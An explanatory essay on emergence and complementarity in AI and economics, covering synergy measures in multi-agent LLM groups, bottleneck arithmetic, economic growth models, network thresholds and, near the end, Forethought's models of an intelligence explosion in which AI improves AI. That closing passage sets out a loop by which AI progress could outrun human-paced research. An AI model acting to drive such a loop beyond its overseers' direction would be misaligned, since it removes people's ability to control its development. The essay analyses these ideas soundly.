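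Riedl tested for emergence at three scales. For pairs, he measured how much two agents' current guesses together reveal about both agents' next guesses, beyond what either reveals alone. For the whole group, he checked whether its current error predicts its next error better than the ten agents' separate predictions added together. For trios, he measured how well three agents together predict the group's next error, and whether the trio improves on its best pair. He compared the results with those from shuffled data to distinguish coordination from coincidence.

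The pair and group tests found synergy in all three conditions. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the group test at the usual 5% level, no more than expected by chance, so the evidence rests on pooling hundreds of groups. It was weakest in the groups told to think about one another (p = 0.02) and far stronger in the groups with plain instructions. The instruction to think about others instead affected stability. Trios in those groups predicted the group's next error, while trios in the other two conditions predicted almost nothing. But a third agent added about nothing to the best pair. The groups had settled into pairwise alignment with a shared signal and showed no sign of a richer structure among three agents.

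Success rates did not differ significantly among the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted whether a group would succeed, but groups did better when they had both, and each raised the benefit of the other by 27% on the log-odds scale. Riedl interprets the redundancy as alignment on a common goal and the synergy as complementary roles. An analysis of whether the instruction improved performance by raising synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

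The task was hard for the agents because it was divided among them. A single agent controlling the whole sum could find any target up to 1,000 in at most ten guesses by repeatedly halving the range. Riedl does not claim that the group beats one agent, and he tested only this game. Three larger models did about as well as GPT-4.1, while the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to stop swinging. Qwen3, a model trained to reason at length, sometimes got stuck in endless loops reasoning about what the others would do.

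### A standard for claims of emergence

Riedl and Rosas want AI researchers to adopt the measure generally. Researchers use "emergence" to describe a model gaining an unexpected skill, a team of agents beating one agent, and a person and an AI succeeding together where each fails alone. These claims rest on different standards, so they cannot be compared. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

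The proposal has already been useful for studying how language models work internally. Riedl and Rosas describe work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who measured synergy between pairs of attention heads, the components that let a model relate one word to another. Synergy was concentrated in the middle layers, and redundancy in the early and late ones. Untrained networks did not have this concentration of synergy, and removing synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones. This is evidence that training organises the network, though the study measured only pairs of heads, a small sample of the possible interactions.

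Sampling is hard to avoid because the number of kinds of information in the decomposition grows very quickly as sources are added. Two sources give 4 kinds, three give 18, four give 166, five give 7,579 and six give more than 7.8 million. Riedl and Rosas accept that a full calculation is intractable for six or more sources. Researchers therefore measure pairs or triplets, or compute a single figure for the balance between synergy and redundancy. A modest sensor network has far more than six sources, so any figure for its total synergy would be partial.

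The choice of rule for redundancy is a more serious problem. Researchers have proposed many rules, some with incompatible requirements, and Riedl and Rosas say that none is best everywhere. In the two-beacon example, where the question is which corner the person is in, each beacon intuitively supplies a unique bit. The common rule instead counts the smaller single-source amount, 1 bit, as redundant, which leaves no unique information and produces 1 bit of synergy between two unrelated sensors.

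Riedl's test on pairs of agents has the same form, because its target is the next guess of both agents. Two agents that ignored each other and repeated their own habits could score as synergistic under either of the redundancy rules he used, so the test needs his controls. One control shifts the agents' records in time relative to one another, which preserves each agent's habits but breaks any coordination between them.

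Theory also leaves the person studying the system to choose the parts, the outcome and the timescale. Riedl and Rosas say that their definition, unlike the "emergent abilities" of Wei and colleagues, does not depend on how performance is scored. That is true of the choice between exact match and partial credit, but the person studying the system still decides what the outcome is, and that decision can create or remove the synergy, as the staircase question shows.

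### Better than the best part

A manager deciding whether to combine two things usually wants to know whether the combination beats the better one alone. If it does not, using the better one is simpler and probably cheaper. Knowing whether there is synergy does not settle this. Riedl's groups had synergy on a game that one agent could win more easily. Conversely, a household that takes its rain forecast from one service and its wind forecast from another, because each is good at one thing, does better than it would with either service alone, without any synergy.

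Experiments on people working with AI show how hard it is for a combination to beat the better of its parts. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combinations did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content, though only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

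The result also depended on whether the person or the AI was the better judge. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, so the pair did worse than the AI alone. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Even that gain does not require synergy, because choosing between the two answers could produce it. If the two make mistakes independently, both are wrong on only about 5% of the pictures, so someone who always knew which of them to trust would score about 95%.

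These averages are out of date, because most of the experiments predate the wide use of chatbots, and many gave people a prediction that they could only accept or reject. Riedl and Weidmann later compared how people performed alone and in conversation with an AI model. Riedl and Rosas use the results to argue for true synergy. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they cannot simply have copied its answers. They changed a wrong answer to a right one on 17–19% of the easiest questions and 31–38% of the hardest.

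The argument is good but not conclusive. A model that gets a question wrong by itself may still provide useful information about it, in which case some of the gain comes from information unique to the AI. Hard questions also leave more wrong answers to correct. And choosing questions that the AI gets wrong guarantees that it does badly on them alone, so the result does not establish that the pair beats the AI over a whole test. Riedl and Rosas report that people who were worst at judging what others are thinking gained nothing from the AI, but the estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with a sizeable gain or loss.

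For teams made only of AI agents, the most systematic comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT. They tested 180 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving single agents and teams the same tools and the same limit on how much text they could read and write. On financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts at once, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Messages between agents count toward the text limit, which leaves less text for working on the problem.

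Agents that worked separately and never checked one another amplified errors about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold when they had a coordinator. Once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time, adding more agents brought little or no benefit and sometimes made results worse. Newer models will have changed these numbers, and Kim and colleagues did not set out to measure safety, though teams can also act less safely than single agents. The pattern is still informative because the same models, combined in the same way, did better or worse than a single agent depending on whether the task could be divided.

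Synergy therefore supports only the weak reading of the second premise. A measurement of synergy compares a system with its own parts, but a qualitative transition is a change from earlier systems. Thermostats have had synergy since the nineteenth century, since whether a boiler should run depends on both the room temperature and the thermostat setting, and neither is enough to decide it alone. To count as a qualitative transition, a predictive fire system must also pass the function test or the dynamics test, and measuring synergy cannot show whether it does.

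## Complementary technologies and bottlenecks

Synergy measures information, but a factory owner choosing between sensors, forecasting software and a package of both wants to know how each would affect output. Economists call two things complements when having more of one raises the gain from having more of the other. In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used complementarity to explain why manufacturers were changing machines, stock levels, product ranges and other things together, when each change alone might not have been profitable.

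Let f(1,1) be a firm's output with both technologies, f(1,0) and f(0,1) its output with only one of them, and f(0,0) its output with neither. The technologies are complements if the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains:

f(1,1) − f(0,0) > [f(1,0) − f(0,0)] + [f(0,1) − f(0,0)]

Quantities that vary smoothly are complements when their cross-derivative is positive. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) gives the example of a firm whose output Z is the product of its workers' outputs Y, so that ∂²Z/∂Yᵢ∂Yⱼ > 0. A small improvement by one worker adds more to the firm's output when the other workers produce more.

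### Steps that must all succeed

The multiplying rule comes from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, in which a product has value only if every step goes right. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the name to the space shuttle Challenger, which launched in record cold in 1986 and exploded after its rubber seals, called O-rings, turned brittle and leaked.

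If the fire system's four steps again fail independently and each works 90% of the time, the whole chain works 0.90⁴ = 0.656 of the time. Raising all four steps to 99% lifts this to 0.99⁴ = 0.961, a gain of 0.305. Raising only one step to 99% lifts it to 0.722, a gain of 0.066, and four separate gains of that size add up to 0.262. The steps are complements because improving them together gains more than the sum of improving each alone. The change is still not qualitative, because the system does what it did before and the same multiplication still predicts how often it works.

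Even the surplus depends on whether one counts successes or compares ratios. Each improvement multiplies the success rate by 1.1, and all four multiply it by 1.1⁴, or 1.46. In ratios, the joint improvement is exactly the four separate ones compounded, so there is no surplus. An owner who cares how many fires the system handles should count successes, but a claim that the system is of a new kind shouldn't depend on that choice.

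Complementarity also depends on how the parts connect. Suppose two detectors each work 90% of the time, fail independently, and can each raise the alarm alone. Together they succeed 99% of the time. Improving one of them to 99% adds 0.9 percentage points, and improving both adds 0.99, which is less than the 1.8 points from summing the separate gains. The two detectors are substitutes, so improving one makes improving the other less valuable.

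### Steps that all take time

A bottleneck is the slowest or scarcest step in a process, and it limits the whole process however much the other steps improve. Suppose a job has four steps that take equal time, and engineers make each step 100 times faster, one step at a time.

| Steps sped up 100-fold | Time left, share of original | Speed of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1× |
| One | 75.25% | 1.33× |
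| Two | 50.5% | 1.98× |
| Three | 25.75% | 3.88× |
| Four | 1% | 100× |

Each improvement removes 24.75% of the original time. But speed is the inverse of time, so the first improvement multiplies the speed by 1.33 and the last by almost 26. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer.

The table shows how a sudden leap can follow a long disappointment. After three large improvements the job is not even four times faster, which a sceptic can fairly call modest. But a forecast of the fourth result based on the first three would be wrong by a factor of more than ten. Enthusiasts may overlook that the leap requires removing the last limit almost completely. If engineers speed up 95% of the fourth step and the other 5% takes as long as before, the whole job becomes about 45 times faster instead of 100.

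A system can also become able to do something new at a different point from the leap in speed. Suppose collecting readings, forecasting the fire, choosing a route and changing the signs take ten minutes in all, and the room reaches flashover after five. With two steps sped up, the signs change after 5 minutes 3 seconds, just too late. With three, they change after about 2 minutes 35 seconds. The system therefore passes the function test at the third improvement, which only doubles its speed. The fourth speeds it up far more but only gives people more time.

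*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a real case of the same arithmetic, in which a robot took over cable soldering in a motor factory. One operator had previously spent 319 seconds per motor on three tasks in turn: dipping circuit boards (72.6 seconds), soldering (162.8) and quality checks (83.6). With the robot soldering, this stage took 160–176 seconds, which raised its throughput by 81–99%. The whole motor takes 3,196.6 seconds to make, however, so the researchers estimate that total production rose by only 4.7–5.2%. Cutting the stage's time to zero would have added about 11%. These estimates are based on the total working time per motor. If the factory's stages run at the same time, output depends on the slowest station, and the true gain could be zero or much larger.

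### Buying in bundles

Firms choose which steps to improve, and complementarity can make that choice change abruptly. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a job as a set of tasks whose qualities multiply, as in Kremer's theory. In this model, as Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks, and each task's quality rises with the time spent on it. If the firm rents a machine to do one task at a fixed quality, the worker has more time for the others, which economists call the focus effect.

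For example, a worker does four tasks, and the day's output is worth 1. A machine can do any one of the tasks as well as the worker has been doing it. With one machine, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three tasks, and output rises to (4/3)³, or 2.37. With two machines, the worker has twice as much time for each of the other two, and output rises to 2², or 4. The second machine adds more than the first, 1.63 compared with 1.37. If a machine costs 1.45 a day, buying one loses money, but buying two earns a small profit.

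As the machines improve gradually, the firm does best to rent none at 98% of the worker's original quality but two at 99%. Gans and Goldfarb conclude from this jump in adoption that smooth progress can still lead to bundled decisions. They also find that workers' income can rise while machines take over some of the tasks, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. A reader replying to Imas added that workers in such jobs would therefore become more and more valuable until the last task was automated, and then suddenly lose their jobs.

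The gain from AI also depends on where tasks sit in a workflow. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as one chain. A firm may give AI a step that people do better, to avoid breaking the chain. Two workflows with the same number of steps suited to AI can gain very different amounts, depending on whether those steps are next to each other. The return on better AI can also fall for a while before it rises. The data agree with the theory in that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones.

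People's learning can also delay the gains. *Workflows and Automation* presents a model in which doing one task keeps a worker good at related ones, so workers keep doing tasks a machine could do. Automating the first few tasks in a closely linked cluster therefore raises output little or not at all, while automating the rest raises it more.

Mechanical call switching existed in the 1880s, but the American telephone company AT&T began replacing its operators only in the late 1910s and took decades more to finish. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to the operators' central place in the business. Operators once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, and nearly every other activity had developed around them, so the company had to change those activities along with the switching equipment.

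### Testing whether joined technologies pay more

Helper, Martins and Seamans describe factories that combine sensors, wi-fi and prediction software, an approach known in manufacturing as "Industry 4.0". To test whether two of these technologies raise output per worker by more than the sum of their separate effects, a researcher needs four groups of similar factories: some with neither technology, some with only the first, some with only the second and some with both. Suppose their output per worker averages 100, 103, 102 and 112. The joint gain is 12 and the separate gains add up to 5, so complementarity accounts for the remaining 7.

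But those 7 points could also come from better management in the factories that bought both, since firms do not adopt technology at random. *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms* (Zolas and colleagues, 2020) used a Census Bureau survey of more than 850,000 firms and found that most firms using AI or other advanced technologies also used more common ones, such as cloud computing and digital records. The advanced technologies were concentrated in larger and older firms. Complementarity would produce this pattern, but so would money and good management. The pattern also makes the comparison harder because few firms have AI without digital records, and comparing every combination of three technologies requires eight groups.

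Researchers can address this problem in several ways. Comparing each firm with its own past accounts for lasting differences in quality between firms, but not for a new manager who buys the software and fixes everything else in the same year. Researchers can also check that the gains follow adoption, or use an outside cause of adoption, such as a regulation that makes some firms adopt a technology regardless of how well they are doing. The cleanest method would be to assign each technology at random, but hardly anyone does that with whole factories.

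In *The Power of Prediction*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Wang Jin and Kristina McElheran (2021) used the timing of gains and an outside push of this kind. With the Census Bureau, they surveyed more than 30,000 American factories about predictive analytics, software that forecasts things like demand or breakdowns. Factories that used it sold up to $918,000 more than similar competitors, but only if they also had substantial investment in information technology, educated workers, or production designed for continuous flow. This is good evidence that prediction needs complements. It also counts against treating convergence as a matter of technology alone, since two of the three complements were educated workers and production design. Information technology is a broad category, so the result can't establish whether sensors, cloud computing and AI form a three-way complement.

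Company case studies sound more impressive but are weaker evidence. The World Economic Forum describes Octopus Energy, a British supplier whose platform coordinates more than 400,000 household devices and uses AI to decide when to charge cars and batteries. Research on its car charging found that bills fell by £343 a year on average and households' peak demand by 42%. The gain from the combined system is real, but the comparison included no households with only the platform or only the AI, so it can't show how much combining them contributed. More usefully, the Forum observes that a combination relieves one bottleneck and exposes another. For instance, better materials and chemistry made lithium-ion batteries practical, and the limits then became heat, charging speed and the supply of critical minerals.

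### From writing code to shipping it

The best recent measurements of a moving bottleneck come from software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and studied three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that write code while the developer watches, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, when fewer people used AI privately. They also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, to check that the method did not produce gains by itself.

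Developers who adopted all three kinds of tool produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, but the gains were smaller at each later stage of the process. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), worked on 50% more projects and finished 30% more releases. In the four app marketplaces studied, the number of new apps generally rose from 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of them.

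Part of the contrast between 180% and 30% is an artefact. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* explains that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. The 30% therefore reflects only the first two kinds of tool. Commits rose by about 140% for those tools, so the gap remains large.

Demirer and colleagues explain it with a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the stage below with effort such as reviewing and testing. If the output from below grows by a factor A and the effort stays fixed, the stage's own output grows by

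[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly a stage responds to input from the previous stage, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more code can make up for less human effort. Their estimate of σ is 0.25, so ρ is −3. With θ at one half, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by about 21%, which is most of the 26% gain that an infinite amount of code would give.

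The estimate measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and AI may produce longer or less useful code. Some of the gain that seems to disappear between stages may therefore never have existed, in which case human effort is less of a bottleneck than the low σ implies. Demand for new apps may be weak because the apps are poor or because people take time to find them. Eastwood quotes Demirer's view that the coding workflow predates AI and that firms can move people to the later stages or use AI there as well.

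Science may be going through a similar shift, with testing ideas as the new bottleneck. Suppose a laboratory can test eight ideas a month. If AI helps its researchers produce twenty ideas a month instead of ten, the laboratory still tests eight, and its backlog of untested ideas grows by twelve a month instead of two.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* gives an example of how far apart the two speeds can be. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. In 2024 Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent, which returned five ranked explanations within two days. The first was the team's own unpublished hypothesis. The comparison overstates the AI's advantage, since much of the team's time had gone into proving the idea. Still, it suggests one way a laboratory can gain from AI without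 testing any faster. If the ranking is good, the laboratory can use its eight tests on better ideas, so a longer backlog isn't necessarily wasted work.

### Weak links in a whole economy

Economists have extended the arithmetic to whole countries. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a fixed set of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. Firms switch a task to machines when that becomes cheaper. Because σ is below 1, no amount of one task can make up for a shortage of another, and the scarce tasks act as weak links. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, total output multiplies by

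(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, infinite free software would raise output by 2%. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, output would rise by less than 1%. They estimate that tasks someone could do remotely with a computer make up about a third of the economy. Infinite productivity at all of these tasks would raise output by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3, by half if σ is 0.5, and to more than three times its present level if σ is 0.75. Conversable Economist reports a later calculation by Jones in which AI replaces half of all inputs and output rises by 19%, the figure the same formula gives when σ is 0.2.

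So the forecast depends heavily on σ. The coding study's estimate of 0.25 is close to the values Jones and Tonetti use, but it comes from a single industry and from tools that had only recently arrived. Firms can usually substitute more easily when they have years rather than months to redesign their work, so the long-run σ is probably higher.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If that share had stayed at its 1950 level while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. These estimates rely on ChatGPT's judgments, decade by decade, of how far machines had taken over each task, a method Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their estimate of how much faster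 machines improve than people drops from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Their simulations of the future start from this history. If AI continues the past pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If every machine in the economy starts improving as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040 in the March 2026 version, a figure Jones raised to 13% in slides from May. Growth accelerates because automation also speeds up the research that leads to more automation. In the fast case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. This result marks where the model stops behaving like today's economy and is not a literal forecast.

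Growth cannot keep accelerating if people must always do even a small share of the tasks. If that share is 5%, infinite productivity at the other 95% multiplies output by 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), or about 3.6 when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3. After that, growth slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. As in the four-step table, the outcome depends on whether the last limit is removed.

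*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links delay benefits but may hasten harm, because damage to one link can have severe effects. Improving a financial system requires improving many parts of it, but disrupting it may require breaking into only one. A system that combines sensing, platforms and AI could therefore have dangerous effects long before it has large economic ones.

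The model has a fixed list of tasks, which limits what it can show about a qualitative transition. It can include new ways of doing an old task, so the ox, the tractor and the satellite-guided tractor all count as ways to till the soil. It leaves out products and services that nobody had before, which Jones and Tonetti defer to later work. Their results can therefore help show how fast an economy grows and whether its growth follows new dynamics, but not whether it has started to do new kinds of things.

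### Whether the last bottleneck will go

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to how seriously economists take weak links. Some replies to Jones and Tonetti accept their framework and dispute only the dates. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than double the 13% in Jones's fast case. Jones and Tonetti name tasks that people may still do for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or calming a patient with dementia through the night. Bayesian Investor thinks AI will be better than people by about 2030 at whichever of those tasks growth requires, and that the same model should produce the faster growth if it uses those dates.

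The case for the early date is that AI has become general. Past machines each did a narrow job, so they automated tasks one at a time and left many undone. A system whose learning carries over from one task to another could automate many of the remaining tasks at once. Bayesian Investor adds that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the change.

That objection to the data is fair. The extension from thinking to physical work is weaker, because it rests mainly on AI's rapid gains at mental tasks and on robots that have shown dexterity in particular jobs. Bayesian Investor also expects other limits, such as energy, to remain after human labour stops being one. If energy becomes the scarce input, the formula for weak links applies to it as it did to labour, and growth of 30% a year would require either very fast growth in energy supplies or far less energy per unit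 of output.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) does not fully support either view. In its model, data improves the machines already in use and also lets machines take on new tasks. Even where machines eventually do everything, the share of tasks left to people shrinks slowly, as a power law in time. For example, a share proportional to 1/t that is 10% in year 20 is still 5% in year 40 and 2.5% in year 80. Economic growth can nevertheless become explosive once the capital stock grows along with automation, while wages stagnate in the long run.

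Economic statistics may be a poor guide to which side is right. In their slower simulation, Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do every task, one in which people always keep 3% of tasks, and one in which people's share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth eventually becomes explosive in the first and very slow in the second, yet the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. An earlier answer would have to come from studying the tasks that remain and what stops machines from doing them.

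## Thresholds and self-reinforcing loops

Removing the last bottleneck can turn steady progress into a leap. The third premise, that gains reinforce each other past a threshold, relies on two other ways this can happen. Separate things can become connected enough to act as one system, and a change can feed back into its own cause. In both cases, the outcome depends on whether a certain number is above or below 1.

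### When small clusters join

In a network of a million devices with links between randomly chosen pairs, two devices belong to the same cluster if a message can travel between them along the links. With an average of 0.9 links per device, the largest cluster holds well under 1% of the devices. With 1.1, one cluster holds about 18%, although the number of links has risen only from 450,000 to 550,000. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed around 1960 that a giant cluster appears when the average passes 1.

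Let c be the average number of links per device and S the share of devices in the giant cluster. A device is outside the cluster only if none of its links leads into it. On average cS of its links do, and because the links are random, the chance that none does is exp(−cS). That chance must equal the share outside, 1 − S, so

S = 1 − exp(−cS)

At c = 0.9 the only solution is zero. S is about 18% at c = 1.1, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2.

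The giant cluster grows gradually once the network passes the threshold of 1 link per device. At 1.01 links per device, it holds only about 2% of devices. Below the threshold, a new link usually joins two tiny clusters, and the largest cluster remains a negligible share of the network. Above it, that share grows with the number of links. This change in behavior passes the dynamics test, even though the cluster's size never jumps.

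Two connected devices are linked if one can use the other's readings or act on its commands. For data, the nodes could be records in separate databases, linked when they share a detail, such as a phone number, that lets somebody match them. Past the threshold, a chain of matches can lead from a pharmacy's files to a car park's. Two AI agents are linked if one will act on the other's messages. A link that works only half the time counts as half a link, so agents that average 2.2 such links are barely past the threshold.

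Random networks are a poor model of platforms. If every device has a single link to one hub, the average is just under 2 links per node and the whole network is connected, compared with 80% of a random network with as many links. The hub's owner does not have to wait for links to accumulate. The change can still be abrupt, but someone chooses when it happens, and the devices lose their connection to each other if the hub fails. Connecting devices also doesn't give them new abilities by itself. A million thermostats that can exchange messages still only control heating until someone writes a program that uses the network.

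In a random network below the threshold, the average device belongs to a cluster of 1/(1 − c) devices, which is 2 at c = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. This is because the average device has c direct neighbours, about c² neighbours of neighbours, and so on, and 1 + c + c² + … adds up to 1/(1 − c). The same sum applies to feedback loops.

### Loop gain

When a microphone stands near its loudspeaker, it picks up some of the sound, which the system amplifies again. If a change of 1 returns as g after one pass, g is the loop gain, and the total change is 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g) when g is below 1. The loop doubles the change at a gain of 0.5, multiplies it by 10 at 0.9 and by 100 at 0.99. At a gain of 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the sound grows into a howl until the amplifier reaches full power.

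When the gain is near 1, small increases in it have large effects. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total from 2 to 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the total from 10 to 20. The loop also takes longer to settle. It reaches 90% of its final effect after three passes at a gain of 0.5, 21 at 0.9 and 229 at 0.99.

Business writers often apply this idea to data and call the result a data network effect. A company's users supply data that improves its model, and the better model attracts more users. This is the version of the third premise closest to ordinary sensors and platforms.

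The gain of such a loop tends to fall as the product improves. Suppose a translation app's error rate falls in proportion to the 0.3 power of its data, so that 10% more data removes 2.8% of the remaining errors. Suppose also that each percentage point off the error rate brings in 20% more users. At an error rate of 30%, 10% more users supply enough data to remove 0.85 points, which brings in 17% more users. The gain is 1.7, so each round of growth is larger than the last. The gain drops below 1 at an error rate of about 18%. At 10% it is 0.56, and the loop only roughly doubles the growth the company achieves by other means. At 1% it is 0.06, and the loop hardly matters.

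The loop also weakens because new data increasingly repeats the old, and because rivals can buy data elsewhere or train on a stronger model's outputs. Some events are also too rare to supply much data. Most buildings never burn, so sensors in a thousand buildings mostly record ordinary days. The fire in the opening example is therefore a poor candidate for a data loop, however well the system works.

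Revenue may sustain a self-reinforcing loop where data does not. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd describes how revenue pays for computing power, which makes better models, which bring in more revenue. By his figures, the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Todd points out that OpenAI has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. The acceleration therefore does not by itself show that the loop has a gain above 1 and rising. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows threefold a year, and another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third,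 though neither company's growth rate has changed.

### Agents that take on roles

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) calculates a loop gain for a population of AI agents. Agents meet in pairs and each chooses to go or to defer, like two people at a narrow doorway. If both go, each loses 1. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, that agent gets 6 and the other gets 2. In equilibrium, agents with no way to tell who should go choose at random and earn 2.5 each on average. A pair that always splits the roles averages 4 per agent.

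Each agent keeps a gradually fading record of its past choices. When two agents meet, each gets a noisy reading of how its record compares with its partner's. If an agent's record seems to lean more toward going than its partner's, it goes. Otherwise it defers. The choice then enters its record, so an agent that happened to go a few times becomes slightly more likely to go again.

Whether these accidental differences grow or fade depends on the product of four factors:

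- Persistence: how strongly each choice marks the record, relative to how fast the record fades.
- Capacity: how well an agent interprets a noisy signal. This rises with the square root of the number of observations it combines, so four times as many observations double it.
- Channel: how clearly agents can read one another's standing, and how the platform pairs them.
- Convention: how much weight the population gives to the record in a particular kind of task. Puelma Touzel calls the convention a schema, and lets it strengthen when agents profit from following it.

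When the loop's gain is below 1, chance differences between agents die away, although the loop still amplifies the spread of their records by a factor of 1/(1 − gain). Above 1, the population splits into agents who go and agents who defer, and the split sustains itself without anyone assigning the roles.

Because the factors multiply, an increase in any one of them can take the product past 1. Suppose the gain is 0.6 when agents meet at random. If the platform instead pairs the highest-standing agents with the lowest-standing ones, the channel factor doubles and the gain becomes 1.2. Roles then appear although no agent has changed, so testing the agents individually would not detect the cause. Puelma Touzel applies the result to the patchwork hypothesis of artificial general intelligence, in which general ability comes from many limited agents working together.

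Puelma Touzel also derives a minimum capacity below which no pairing scheme can produce roles. By the same formula, the platform can lower this minimum by making the signals clearer or the records longer-lasting.

When there are many kinds of task, each has its own convention and threshold. If all the conventions are equally strong, the roles appear together in what Puelma Touzel calls an avalanche. If each is weaker than the last by a constant ratio, the roles appear one after another as the gain rises. If one is much stronger than the rest, one role appears early and the others appear all at once after a gap. A gap with no new roles is therefore poor evidence that the change is over. In one comparison, two populations each developed one role at a gain of 1, but the remaining roles appeared only at a gain of 13 in one population and 104 in the other.

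The agents' records could give earlier warning, because their spread below the threshold shows how close each role is. The measured spreads in that comparison differed by only 7%, so a reliable forecast needs a large sample of agents. The platform also has to allow access to their records. In one case, changing the mix of tasks so that roles arrived at more predictable intervals reduced the gains from coordination by roughly 40%, and an operator has little reason to give up those gains.

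Puelma Touzel uses theory and simulation and observes no deployed system. The model assumes that agents display their standing honestly and that the set of possible conventions is fixed. It also treats departures from rational choice as noise, though Puelma Touzel grants that language models depart from it in ways that are harder to describe. Riedl's number-guessing experiment is the nearest test, because its groups also failed when every agent made the same move, but Riedl did not measure a loop gain or push one through 1. The model gives a precise example of smooth improvement changing how a population behaves, and it includes a number that an experiment could measure.

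### AI that improves AI

A more ambitious proposal is a loop in which AI does the research that improves AI. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop makes AI progress speed itself up. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three loops. AI finds better algorithms and training methods in the software loop, designs better chips in the chip-technology loop, and helps to make more chips in the chip-production loop. A software explosion would need only the first loop, an "AI-technology" explosion would need the first two, and a "full-stack" explosion would need all three.

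The distinction matters because loops that run side by side add their gains. If each improvement in AI led to a further improvement 0.6 times as large through software, 0.3 times through chip design and 0.3 times through chip production, software alone would multiply the initial improvement by 2.5. Software and chip design together would multiply it by 10. With all three, the gain would be 1.2, and growth would continue until something saturated. In this example, loops that would each fade on their own sustain growth together, as the third premise claims.

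Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) extends the argument to physical production. In its scenario, AI first directs human workers, then robots take over the manual work, and factories build the robots and machines for more factories. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* surveys three feedback loops, the first being the intelligence explosion. It assumes that AI abilities will keep advancing and describes what would follow, so it is not evidence that the loops will start.

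Whether the software loop speeds up depends on a returns parameter, usually written r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and twice the efficiency means twice the research per year. If A is efficiency and K is total effort, then A is proportional to Kʳ, and K grows at a rate proportional to A. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

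| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | About 510 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
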